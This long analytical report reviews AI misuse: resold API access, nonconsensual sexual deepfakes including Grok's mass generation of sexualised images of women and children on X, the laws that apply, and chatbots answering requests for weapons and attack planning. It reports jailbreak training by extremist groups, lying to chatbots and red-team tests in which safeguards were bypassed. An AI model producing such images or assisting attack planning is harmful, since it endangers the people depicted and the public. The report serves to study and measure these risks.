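Identity checks have a different weakness, which is that people can use access someone else obtained. Microsoft already restricted the Azure OpenAI Service to customers who met its criteria, but the thieves used keys from customers who had passed the check. Others buy access through a middleman. Intezer's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* describes services that take cryptocurrency without asking for identification and then fund a legitimate account for the buyer. If the AI company closes the account, it learns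 nothing useful about the buyer, who can replace the account cheaply. Chinese resellers similarly use accounts registered abroad.

These checks probably deter people who would otherwise open an account in their own name. To catch resellers, AI companies also have to look for accounts whose activity looks like that of many people. Team Cymru has given them the addresses of the relays it found, which they can block. The first 10,867 relays were spread over 457 networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11% of them, so no single host could shut down most of the trade. Blocking a relay also cuts off programmers who only wanted Claude at a lower price or in a country where Anthropic does not sell it, and many of them will look for another relay.

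## Sexual images made without consent

Storm-2139's customers allegedly needed stolen keys and special software to make sexual pictures of celebrities. In the last days of 2025, anyone with an X account could get similar pictures by replying to a photograph and asking Grok to change it. Researchers use at least five abbreviations for AI-generated sexual images of real people made without their consent. The press usually calls them deepfakes, though the word also covers nonsexual fakes.

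Specialists sell sexual images made without consent, run services that generate them, or retrain models to produce them. Mainstream products with weak safeguards also generate them, for people who might never have looked for a specialist.

### Specialist suppliers

The forum seller who offered nude pictures of "any girl" in 2023 said that he and three partners had created the AI themselves. Nudify apps, sites and bots automate this trade. The customer only has to upload a photograph of a clothed person and pay, and the service turns it into a fake nude or sexual image. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) cites a study of 20 nudify websites, many of which target women and offer to show them in sexual positions. According to *It Takes a Forum* (2026), nudify tools promoted on mainstream platforms have reached millions of users, and investigators found more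 than 100 such apps in Apple's and Google's stores. Marsh's *Sexualized images on X* quotes a post asking readers whether they had ever wanted to see "your neighbor or a girl you know" without clothes.

Some people retrain open-weight image models on photographs of one person, so that the model can draw that person in any scene. Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, counted 810 versions of one popular model that imitated particular people, and 411 with sexual titles. They suspect that some makers leave the sexual purpose out of the title to comply with the hosting websites' rules. Customers can also commission a model. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) found that 289 of 321 requests for imitations of real people on one marketplace concerned women. Only 24 requests were openly sexual, but a model that reproduces someone's face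 can later be used to make sexual pictures of that person.

Many people make these images for free. On one board of 4chan, an anonymous forum, members post photographs and ask others to turn them into sexual fakes. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, collected 3,661 threads from the board over 41 days in early 2026 and identified 24,105 fakes, a third of them videos. Members used one family of open-weight models to make about 42% of the images and another to make two-thirds of the videos. A small group, the busiest of whom made 780 items, produced many of the fakes and taught newcomers how to make them.

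Cui and colleagues found that 55.8% of the fakes on 4chan showed people who were not celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier studies. They conclude that the practice has spread from public figures to people in the users' own social circles. The comparison exaggerates the change, because much of the earlier research covered MrDeepFakes, a website that allowed only celebrity targets, and 4chan has no such rule. The researchers also assumed that every sexual picture their software classified as AI-made showed a real person, so they would have counted any pictures of invented women as non-celebrities.

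The members' posts are better evidence. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) read a random sample of 1,000 opening posts from the same board, from November 2024 to September 2025. In 861, the poster asked for a sexual fake. Most of these posters seemed to want a fake of a private individual, often a girlfriend, wife, coworker or classmate.

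### Grok on X

Grok has its own account on X, and users talk to it publicly by mentioning it in a reply. X launched a feature for editing images this way on 29 December 2025. Interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Elon Musk, who owns X, shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Users began asking Grok to undress women and children in other people's photographs, and Grok posted the results.

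Fontana and colleagues explain that making a fake and publishing it became a single step on X. Someone who wanted to humiliate a coworker used to need a tool and a photograph, made the picture in private, and then had to publish it somewhere. On X, the photograph was often already posted, and one reply could produce the fake in a thread that the woman and her followers could read.

Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days, according to the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). Musk's posts also advertised the feature, so the weak safeguards can't account for the whole increase.

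Several organisations tried to count the sexual images. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports an early estimate published by Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-made content. The research group AI Forensics released *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) on 5 January. The Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, published separate estimates on 22 January. The table also includes a later study by Fontana and colleagues.

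| Who counted | Period | What they examined | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyleaks, in Indicator | 31 December | The images it could observe | Non-consensual sexualised images | About one a minute |
| AI Forensics | Up to 5 January | More than 20,000 images | Images of people in minimal clothing | 53% |
| New York Times | 1 to 7 January | 525,000 images | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
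| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | 20,000 images chosen at random | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February to 27 March | 50,041 conversations with images | Requests for sexual images of real people that Grok fulfilled | About 3% |

The Times used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, and reporters checked a selection by hand. Applying the 41% to all 4.4 million images gave 1.8 million. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that CCDH's software classed 12,995 of its 20,000 images as sexualised. Applying that share to the 4.6 million images Grok made in those 11 days gives just over three million. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* converts this to 190 a minute, far above Copyleaks' figure, which the company called conservative.

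CCDH counted an image as sexualised if it showed a person in underwear, swimwear or a sexual position, or covered in a fluid meant to look sexual. Neither CCDH nor the Times could check whether the people shown had consented. If a woman asked Grok to edit a photograph of herself to show her in a bikini, that image would count towards the three million, so the number made without consent is probably lower.

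The Times' estimate works out at about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day, while Cui and colleagues found fewer than 600 fakes a day on the 4chan board. MrDeepFakes hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. These figures show that a mainstream product with weak safeguards reached far more people than either website, but they don't measure harm, because the material on those sites was generally more explicit.

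### What X changed

X first limited image generation through Grok's account to paying users. Conger and colleagues date this to 8 January, while Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research* gives 9 January, possibly because of the time difference. The number of images fell sharply. On 14 January, X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers.

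The Times found that Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The new limits did not apply to Grok's separate app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private. Nobody outside the company can count these private images, unlike the public fakes that caused the scandal.

Fontana and colleagues measured what remained on X. They first asked the company for data under the EU's Digital Services Act, which lets researchers request it. After X refused, they set up ten accounts that regularly collected Grok's latest public replies, which probably broke X's rules. This produced about two million conversations. An open-weight model flagged 2,643 in which a user seemed to have asked for and received a sexual image of a real person. A researcher checked them all and confirmed 1,526.

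In 57 of the 1,526 conversations, users wrote as if they were the person in the picture. Excluding these lowers the share of conversations from 3.05% to 2.94%. The wording can't prove whether anyone consented, but a user who writes "her" is probably asking for a picture of someone else.

The difference between this 3% and CCDH's 65% does not measure the effect of X's restrictions, because CCDH counted any image with revealing clothing, whereas Fontana and colleagues required an explicit request about a real person. The researchers have no data from before the restrictions and say they cannot tell whether the problem grew or shrank. It probably shrank somewhat, since the Times saw Grok begin to ignore one of the most common requests. But cases occurred throughout the five weeks, so the new limits had not stopped them all.

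Most of the requests looked like ordinary edits. Users asked for more revealing clothes in 60% of the conversations and for a sexualised outfit in 54%, and three-quarters combined at least two kinds of change. A filter that looks for explicit words will miss many of these requests, because shortening a dress can be abusive in a stranger's photograph even though the same edit is harmless in a fashion designer's sketch. Lefkowitz's audit of 43 incidents, cited by Fontana and colleagues, also found users replacing obvious words with coded ones.

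The 1,526 requests came from 839 users, but the nine most active made about 310 of them, or a fifth. X could have prevented those 310 by closing nine accounts, without improving its filters. The other users would have been harder to stop, since most appeared in the data only once.

*Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (IBTimes UK, June 2026) reported that explicit AI-made images were still available on Grok's platform.

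### Prices as a measure of safeguards

Hughes and colleagues suggest that the prices of sexual fakes could be used to measure how well some safeguards work. Nobody needs to pay a specialist if a mainstream chatbot will make one for any untrained person, but if the chatbot refuses, people who can get around the refusal can charge for it. Prices should therefore rise when safeguards improve and fall when they weaken.

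Their example is the 2023 advert, which offered one picture for $1, ten for $8, 50 for $40 and 90 for $75. The price per picture drops from $1 to 80 cents for packs of ten and 50, then rises to 83 cents for 90. A customer could get 90 pictures for $72 by buying one pack of 50 and four packs of ten. The seller evidently hadn't thought much about his prices, and one such advert is a poor baseline.

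Cui and colleagues mention later nudify services that charge as little as $0.06 an image, more than 90% below the seller's bulk price. Other causes could explain the whole decrease, although Hughes and colleagues' reasoning implies that safeguards have become far weaker. Computing has become cheaper, and an automated website that serves thousands of customers has lower costs than four people on a forum. Nudify services also compete with each other and with people on 4chan who work for free. Many of the services use open-weight models, so changes OpenAI or Google make to their own products don't affect the cost of running these models. The $0.06 price is also the lowest in the range, and the forum advert may not have been the cheapest offer at the time.

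Prices can also rise for reasons unrelated to safeguards. A seller who fears prosecution may charge more. On one commercial service, a video costs about 17 times as much to generate as an image, so the average price would rise if customers switched to video.

Researchers could still use prices to gauge safeguards if they subtracted what the same sellers charge for harmless edits, such as removing a stranger from a holiday photograph, from the price of a sexual fake. Cheaper computing lowers both prices, so its effect would mostly cancel out. The difference would still reflect legal risk and competition as well as safeguards.

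Grok offers a more direct test because the dates are known. If people treat mainstream products and specialists as substitutes, specialists' prices or sales should have dropped in the first days of January 2026 and recovered after X imposed restrictions. If there was no such drop, customers may have wanted more explicit pictures than Grok would make, or pictures nobody else could see. Hughes and colleagues did not collect prices over time, so their proposal remains untested.

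The episode does support their broader argument that it matters how much effort a safeguard requires of users. People could already buy these images in 2023, and determined users had free tools to make them. The volume on X still jumped once users could make one with a single sentence.

### Sexual images of children

Some communities make sexual images of children with models they have retrained themselves. Hughes and colleagues cite a study by Anglia Ruskin University in England, which found that members retrain models to suit their own purposes and to get around restrictions. No company can withdraw these models or see the requests, so the police have to find the people or the images.

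Mainstream products have produced such images too. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample of 20,000 Grok images, and from this it estimated a total of more than 23,000. Because the estimate rests on only 101 images, sampling error alone means the true total could be anywhere between about 19,000 and 28,000, and mistakes in judging age could add to the error. Consent complicates the figures for adults but not these, because a child can't give it. On 15 January, a day after X announced its second set of restrictions, 29 of the 101 images were still online.

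AI Forensics found that 2% of the Grok images it analysed showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. This figure includes non-sexual images, and Google's Gemini model estimated the ages from appearance, which is unreliable around 18. The 2% figure is compatible with CCDH's result, which amounts to 0.5% of all images.

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to find and remove child sexual abuse images, discovered that people had also used Grok's separate app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13, according to Indicator. CCDH's count would have missed these because it covered only what Grok posted on X.

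### Makers, targets and harm

It is harder to study the people who make these images than the people shown in them. According to Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, earlier research identifies money as one of the main motives, along with curiosity, power, revenge and a wish to demean or silence someone. Money explains the nudify services well but very little of what happened on 4chan or X, where users made the images for free and often in front of an audience.

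Some of the requests to Grok were clearly meant to humiliate. CIR's *Grok'd* analyses 1,625 abusive requests collected on a single day in early January. Women were the subject of 72%, and 98% of the requests about women were sexual. Of the requests about men, 66% were sexual, and many asked Grok to make the man look infantile, disgusting or like a racial caricature. A sexual motive seems unlikely in two cases that Indicator describes, in which Grok added a bikini to the body of a woman whom an immigration officer had killed in Minneapolis, and a bikini with a swastika to a photograph of a Holocaust survivor.

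Fontana and colleagues found a similar imbalance. About 81% of the people in their confirmed cases looked feminine, and 86% of the conversations targeted one person. Their software classed about a quarter of the targets as content creators, a quarter as celebrities and 23% as private individuals. These shares are rough, because the software identified a person's public role correctly only 52% of the time in a test, and the two people who checked it often disagreed. Musk was among the most frequent targets.

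Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro write that people surveyed in several countries overwhelmingly condemn making and sharing such images, though some are more lenient about looking at them. In an American survey by Brigham and colleagues, respondents were particularly opposed when the image showed a sexual act. Their answers varied with their gender and with the relationship between the maker and the person shown.

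For the best-known research on the harm, published in 2021, McGlynn and colleagues interviewed 75 people. The interviewees described immediate distress, lasting isolation and a break with their previous social life. The interviews were about sexual image abuse in general and predate today's image models, so they can't establish whether fakes do as much damage as real photographs. But some of the harm occurs even if nobody believes the picture is real. People often post these images with the victim's name or other identifying details, which exposes her to stalking, harassment and extortion.

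Victims can also struggle to get images removed. Qiwei and colleagues tested X's reporting system in 2024. In three weeks, X removed none of the images they reported as non-consensual nudity, but it quickly removed those they reported as copyright violations. American law already gave platforms a strong reason to act on copyright complaints, so the difference suggests that X could remove images promptly when it had to.

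### What the laws reach

A law can target the person who makes or shares an image, the tool that makes it, or the platform that spreads it. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) maps a longer chain that includes the payment services nudify sites depend on, and each of the newest laws covers only part of that chain.

| Law | Maker or sharer | Tool | Platform | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
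| US Take It Down Act | People who publish the image | No | Must remove images after a complaint | Removal duty in force since 19 May 2026 |
| UK Online Safety Act | Left to the criminal law | Limited power over standalone chatbots | Must reduce the risk and remove images | Investigation of X open, no finding yet |
| EU Digital Services Act | No | Only as part of a large platform | Must assess and reduce risks | Investigation of X opened in early 2026 |
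| EU AI Act's nudification ban | No | Yes | No | Applies since 2 December 2026 |

The Take It Down Act makes it a federal crime in the United States to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones. By 2023, 48 states had passed some law on the subject. The Act also requires platforms to remove such images promptly when someone complains, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces this requirement. *It Takes a Forum* points out that the Act doesn't cover people who request the images or promote the tools. That leaves out most posts on the 4chan board, which are requests.

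Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro looked for an early deterrent effect. The House of Representatives passed the bill on 28 April 2025, and MrDeepFakes closed a week later after losing a service provider. The researchers tracked three other websites for 48 weeks. They combined figures from each site's other pornographic sections to estimate how active its section for sexual fakes would have been without these events. Activity exceeded the estimates on all three, by about 737 posts a week on one site, 103 in another's section for AI-made images, and 3,294 on the 4chan board.

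The researchers write in places that the bill caused the increases, but their evidence doesn't establish this. Former users of MrDeepFakes may have moved to these sites when it closed, and the study can't separate the effect of the closure from that of the law. The rise on one website had begun in March, around the time of a British compliance deadline. 4chan had also been offline for eleven days just before the vote. The safest conclusion is that the prospect of a federal crime did not visibly discourage people on these sites. The study ended eight months before the removal duty began, so it can't show whether that part of the law works.

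Britain's Online Safety Act requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate steps to keep users from encountering it, and remove it swiftly once they know about it. Ofcom, the communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January 2026. Three days later, Ofcom (2026) called X's new restrictions "a welcome development" but continued the investigation.

Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), updated on 14 October, announced a narrower focus on illegal content. Ofcom had also found that some accounts without a verified age could reach pornography on X, but it dropped that part for now after the company fixed the fault. It has not yet made a finding on the sexual images. If it concludes that X probably broke the law, it must issue a provisional decision and let the company respond before making a final one. The maximum fine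 is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases a court can order internet providers to block the site.

Ofcom has warned that the British law limits what it can do about standalone chatbots, such as Grok's separate app, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*. X's January restrictions also did not apply to Grok's app and website. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, has opened its own investigation, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*, and may be able to approach the problem differently. The government also confirmed plans in early 2026 to ban nudification tools, but Burton, in *UK steps up action on AI deepfakes as Ofcom probes X*, notes doubts about whether a ban would cover a product with many other uses.

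Ofcom has also put pressure on other companies, warning platforms in September 2026 that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

Authorities in India, Malaysia, France and the United States also began inquiries into Grok in January. The European Commission opened a formal investigation of X under the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Fontana and colleagues argue that their findings fall under the Act because the cases kept recurring and resulted from how X had built Grok into the platform. The activity of the nine busiest accounts slightly weakens this argument, but that of the other 830 users supports it.

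The EU's newest rule, part of an amendment to the AI Act, bans nudification apps and also covers AI-made child sexual abuse material. The European Commission announced that the ban took effect on 2 December 2026, which is too recent for measurable results. The ban is easiest to enforce against a company that advertises an app, takes card payments and needs a place in Apple's or Google's store. It will do much less about the fakes that Cui and colleagues collected, which were mostly made with models that anyone can download and run at home.

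## Requests for weapons instructions

Many people who ask a chatbot how to make a weapon have no use for the answer, unlike those who asked Grok for sexual fakes, who generally wanted the pictures. Developers train models to refuse weapons questions especially firmly, so getting an answer shows that a jailbreak works.

### Tests and threats in the same records

Researchers can send far more forbidden questions than any hobbyist, so counting forbidden requests is a poor way to measure danger. Shen and colleagues sent chatbots 8,250 jailbroken questions about physical harm while testing prompts from 2023, with no intent to hurt anyone. The man who blew up a truck in Las Vegas in January 2025 asked ChatGPT a few questions in ordinary English, and a company relying on such a count would have missed him.

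Later messages may give better clues to a user's intent. Someone testing a jailbreak tends to reword the same question many times and stop once the model answers, while someone planning an attack also needs to know about shops, routes and dates. But a careful tester asks about those too. In spring 2026, staff of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, posed as attackers and asked four chatbots for help. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November, the chatbots suggested specific targets, locations and times. In every case the requests also set off safeguards, as an attacker's requests should, including refusals, deleted answers and suspended accounts.

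Any count of requests for weapons instructions includes those from hobbyists, academics, auditors, the developers' own testers, novelists, and people who are worried or bored. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how many of the remaining requests come from people who intend to build or use a weapon.

### Attackers who used chatbots

Matthew Livelsberger, a 37-year-old American soldier, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas on 1 January 2025, just before it exploded. Fortune (2025) reported that he had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. Police slides described in the AI Incident Database showed that he also asked where he could buy guns and materials along his route. The Las Vegas sheriff, Kevin McMahill, said this was the first case he knew of in the United States in which ChatGPT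 had helped someone build an explosive device (MPR News, 2025).

Livelsberger does not seem to have used a jailbreak. 3DTested, a technology site, described the questions that police showed as simple English without the usual jailbreak phrases, though police had not released all of them. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had given him "information already publicly available on the internet" and had warned him against harmful or illegal activities. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible. Livelsberger was a Green Beret who had served twice in Afghanistan, so he was not a novice, though ChatGPT may have saved him some time.

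In a later American case, the man suspected of a fatal shooting at Florida State University allegedly told ChatGPT about his plans in advance. Florida's attorney general then widened an investigation into OpenAI, according to an article published by the House Homeland Security Committee. The allegation doesn't establish that ChatGPT's answers helped with the plans, or that the suspect needed a jailbreak to get them.

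A chatbot's answers can also matter for reasons other than the information they contain. In 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail took a crossbow to Windsor Castle, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II, after discussing the attempt with a chatbot. He didn't need AI instructions to use the weapon. His case is closer to the worry that chatbots encourage isolated people, which a filter for weapons instructions would not address. In July 2025, Britain's reviewer of terrorism law knew of no other case of this kind and said that the lack of AI-enabled attacks "could suggest the whole issue is overblown", as Nair reported for LADbible.

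### Extremist groups

That judgement looks less reliable since Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge, published a study of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group. She carried out 57 interviews with 27 former members, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. They told her that both of the group's factions used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek for tasks including planning attacks, fixing weapons, designing explosive devices and reviewing completed missions.

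Some of this did involve jailbreaks. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* says that ISIS has reportedly offered training in prompt writing and jailbreaking since 2023, and has taught Boko Haram commanders to get past filters. Both factions set up their own AI units. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that interviewees also described lying to the chatbots about their purpose and using several accounts. Ordinary cybercriminals use the same methods, but without this organized training.

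Other uses may not have required tricking the AI, since the request need not have mentioned a weapon. According to ADF Magazine, when trenches around military bases held up the group's attacks, commanders asked AI for ways to jump over them.

Interviews with former fighters can't measure how much deadlier the group became, and people may overrate a tool that impressed them. The interviewees were last involved in 2024, so they described older models and safeguards. But they included mid-level commanders and technical specialists, who would have known what their units were doing. An armed group already has weapons, materials and people who can tell a good answer from a bad one, so it has less to gain from basic instruction than a lone beginner does, and more to gain from advice.

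Researchers at Moonshot, an organisation that works against online threats, told the German broadcaster DW that extremists have Telegram channels devoted to AI, where they share prompts and links to useful conversations and split the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, finds that extremists have mostly used AI for translation and propaganda, and only recently for planning attacks. It also expects criminal services to make AI easier for extremists to adopt by selling them tools they can't build themselves.

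CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that AI's effect will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with groups relying on ordinary commercial and open-source products. Juelich's interviews are consistent with this. A group that asks a chatbot about a jammed weapon, a trench and a supply route gets slightly better at many tasks.

### DIG AI

DIG AI is a criminal chatbot on the Tor network that is free and needs no account. It would seem to suit extremists who wanted a chatbot of their own. The security company Resecurity, which sells protection against such threats, found it on 29 September 2025 and is the only organisation known to have tested it in any detail.

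Resecurity says in an article for Help Net Security that its analysts ran "numerous tests" on DIG AI, using lists of terms about explosives, drugs, prohibited substances, fraud and other restricted subjects. According to Red Hot Cyber, DIG AI readily answered questions about making explosives and drugs. It also wrote malicious scripts, and Resecurity says it could help people produce sexual images of children.

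These tests show that DIG AI rarely refuses, as its maker promises. Resecurity calls the output sufficient for malicious activity in practice, but doesn't report how many questions it asked, what share DIG AI refused, or any expert's opinion of the answers. A chatbot's confident description of an explosive can be wrong, which may endanger the person asking more than anyone else. Resecurity also didn't compare the answers with search engine results or identify an extremist who had used the service.

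The maker, who goes by Pitch, says that DIG AI is based on "ChatGPT Turbo" and runs on his own computers without any outside cloud service. The two claims can't both be true as stated, because OpenAI has never released its Turbo models for download. Resecurity noticed that some tasks took three to five minutes and concluded that he had little computing power, which would fit a modest open-weight model on a private server.

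Pitch also claimed about 10,000 requests in the first 24 hours. Even if the number is right, it isn't evidence of what people asked, and a free chatbot with no registration attracts the curious. Banners for DIG AI appeared on darknet markets for drugs and stolen payment data. Pitch runs a market himself, so the chatbot may be partly an advertisement for it. eSecurity Planet covered DIG AI again in October 2026, but it retold Resecurity's investigation from the previous year and reported no new test.

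### How often mainstream chatbots answer

A would-be attacker may be able to get help from an ordinary chatbot instead of the dark web. Several organisations have tested how these chatbots respond to people who seem to be planning violence. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* covers a test by CNN and the CCDH, the nonprofit that counted Grok's sexualised images. Tech Against Terrorism's *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* presents a larger benchmark, and DW reports that its requests drew on real terrorist cases.

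| Who tested | What they asked for | What they tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH and CNN, late 2025 | Help with school shootings, assassinations and bombings | Popular chatbots | "Actionable assistance" in about 75% of responses |
| Tech Against Terrorism, 2026 | More than 2,300 requests based on real cases | 27 models | Usable information in 32% of responses |
| GAO, spring 2026 | A complete attack plan from each chatbot | ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok | All four supplied one after GAO bypassed the safeguards |

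Results varied widely between models. In the CCDH and CNN test, Claude discouraged violence 76% of the time, compared with an average of 12% across all the chatbots. Tech Against Terrorism found that open models stripped of their safeguards complied with almost every request. In a newer round of its tests, three in five models failed, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*.

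The definition of help matters here. The CCDH was worried by one response in which ChatGPT offered a campus map to someone asking about school violence. A chatbot shouldn't do that, but campus maps are usually easy to find. Information counts as "usable" if an attacker could use it, even if he already had it.

GAO concedes that the information was not new, but says that the chatbots assembled it into viable plans in less than 12 hours each, where a person might have needed weeks or months. GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, which is more than most testers do. But it didn't have a second team attempt the same job with only a search engine, so the time saved is an estimate. Two of the plans involved a bomb in a vehicle and two an attack on the electrical grid. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack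 Plans* (2026) notes that GAO assigned chatbots to scenarios at random and didn't disclose which had produced which plan. Company officials generally replied that they would keep improving safety.

Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, defends testing models for willingness. In an article for CTC at West Point, a counterterrorism research centre, he argues that a model's abilities set the upper limit of the threat, and that its willingness to cooperate determines what happens below that limit. Developers can test for willingness and reduce it between releases, so he thinks it fair to judge them on it. He is right, though a very willing model with little knowledge will do badly on such a test and be of little use to a terrorist.

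### Stricter filters and paid jailbreaks

Biological and chemical attacks are very rare, but they could kill far more people than a car bomb, so the largest developers have built their strictest safeguards against them. *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026) describes the policies of four companies as of April. Anthropic uses real-time filters to check conversations and restricts the use of Claude in high-risk fields. Google DeepMind sets formal capability thresholds that trigger extra precautions. OpenAI has tightened its handling of sensitive topics, and Meta claims that its Muse Spark model refuses 98% of requests about biological weapons.

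A refusal rate like this is hard to interpret without knowing how persistent the testers were. GAO's staff also met refusals, but then got what they wanted using common methods. Because even one complete answer might matter on this subject, the best measure is how long a skilled person needs to get past the safeguards.

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered rewards of up to $25,000 to test their safeguards against a "universal" jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer a list of test questions about dangerous biology or chemistry. Both companies chose the participants from applicants. OpenAI also required secrecy, which keeps a successful prompt from spreading before the company can block it. Requiring a universal method makes sense because someone working on a weapon would have hundreds of questions and couldn't invent a new trick for each.

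Malware writers and role-players pay monthly for access, but there is little sign of customers who want weapons instructions, and a seller could hardly make a living from them. The best-documented buyers of weapons jailbreaks are AI developers, who pay for them through these bounties. Forum members have noticed this, and the one who wanted to buy a Claude jailbreak in 2025 was told that he was bidding against Anthropic. Bounties also give capable people a lawful reason to ask about weapons, which increases the number of alarming requests from people who mean no harm.

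The strict filters don't cover everything that people call a weapon. According to press coverage quoted on the link blog skybrian, apparently about Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark, the 27 models fully refused 57% of the requests. They declined about 80% of those about explosives but only about a third of those about improvised chemical weapons. The low rate for chemical weapons is surprising, given how much the big developers say about chemistry. But many of the models probably come from companies without such filters, and the filters may be aimed more at agents that could kill thousands of people than at improvised ones.

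### Whether the answers make weapons easier to build

An attacker with written instructions still has to get the materials, do the work without poisoning himself or attracting attention, and notice when something has gone wrong. Biologists call this last ability tacit knowledge, which people pick up by doing laboratory work. The dispute is about how much of this knowledge AI can supply.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment, which took place in a real laboratory with 153 people who had minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Of these, 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, they worked without human guidance on harmless tasks that together resembled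 producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The models ran without safety filters, so filters can't explain the results.

Four people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Its members also tended to get through more of the steps in each task. Pooling the results from all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI reduced the chance of success, to 2.62.

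There were only nine successes across both groups, so the main comparison can't rule out a substantial effect in either direction, though it makes a very large one unlikely for those models and users. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the course of the study, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while people with AI became less convinced that it had.

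Computer-based work gave a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 57 novices worked on eight sets of difficult biology problems, some with AI and some with only the internet. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, and they beat human experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. That comparison favors the novices, however, because they had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks, while the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The models often did better alone than with a novice's help, so people who learn to use them well could gain more.

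About 90% of the participants who gave a view said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. They were answering test questions rather than openly asking for weapons instructions, which may have made refusals less likely.

The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes from the two experiments that AI may help much more with analysis on a computer than with physical work. It adds that people with some university training in biology may benefit more than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can evaluate the answers. Neither experiment was designed to measure the benefit to people with this training, which could matter more than the novices' results.

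Bad advice from the models may also explain the poor results in the laboratory. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Hong and colleagues had also noticed incorrect genetic sequences and materials. If bad advice was a large part of the problem, the participants' lack of manual skill was a smaller part, and a better model would help more. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, but they did not test whether novices using those models would succeed more often in the laboratory.

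Jia, Bostock and Mak go further in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, arguing that inexperience was never a strong barrier because the simplest route to misuse takes only basic laboratory skills. The 2025 trial gives them some support, since five beginners finished the core tasks in eight weeks without AI. But they had a fully equipped laboratory with the right materials in its inventory, and nobody was trying to stop them. Someone working in secret would first have to equip a laboratory and find a supplier without being stopped, and a chatbot's help with a protocol wouldn't solve those problems.

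Automation may eventually reduce the need for hands-on skill. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn plain-language requests into experiments and run the equipment. People still built the laboratory, prepared the chemicals and dealt with breakdowns, and the demonstrations involved no cells or animals. Turner notes that the work doesn't show that a novice could do anything dangerous with AutoDNA.

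Researchers also disagree about what would count as uplift. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) proposes assessing how reliably different users would succeed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks with at least 100 casualties. Livelsberger's questions wouldn't count by that standard, nor would most of what Boko Haram's former members described. The threshold is sensible for deciding whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, but it leaves out the kinds of violence people have actually consulted chatbots about.

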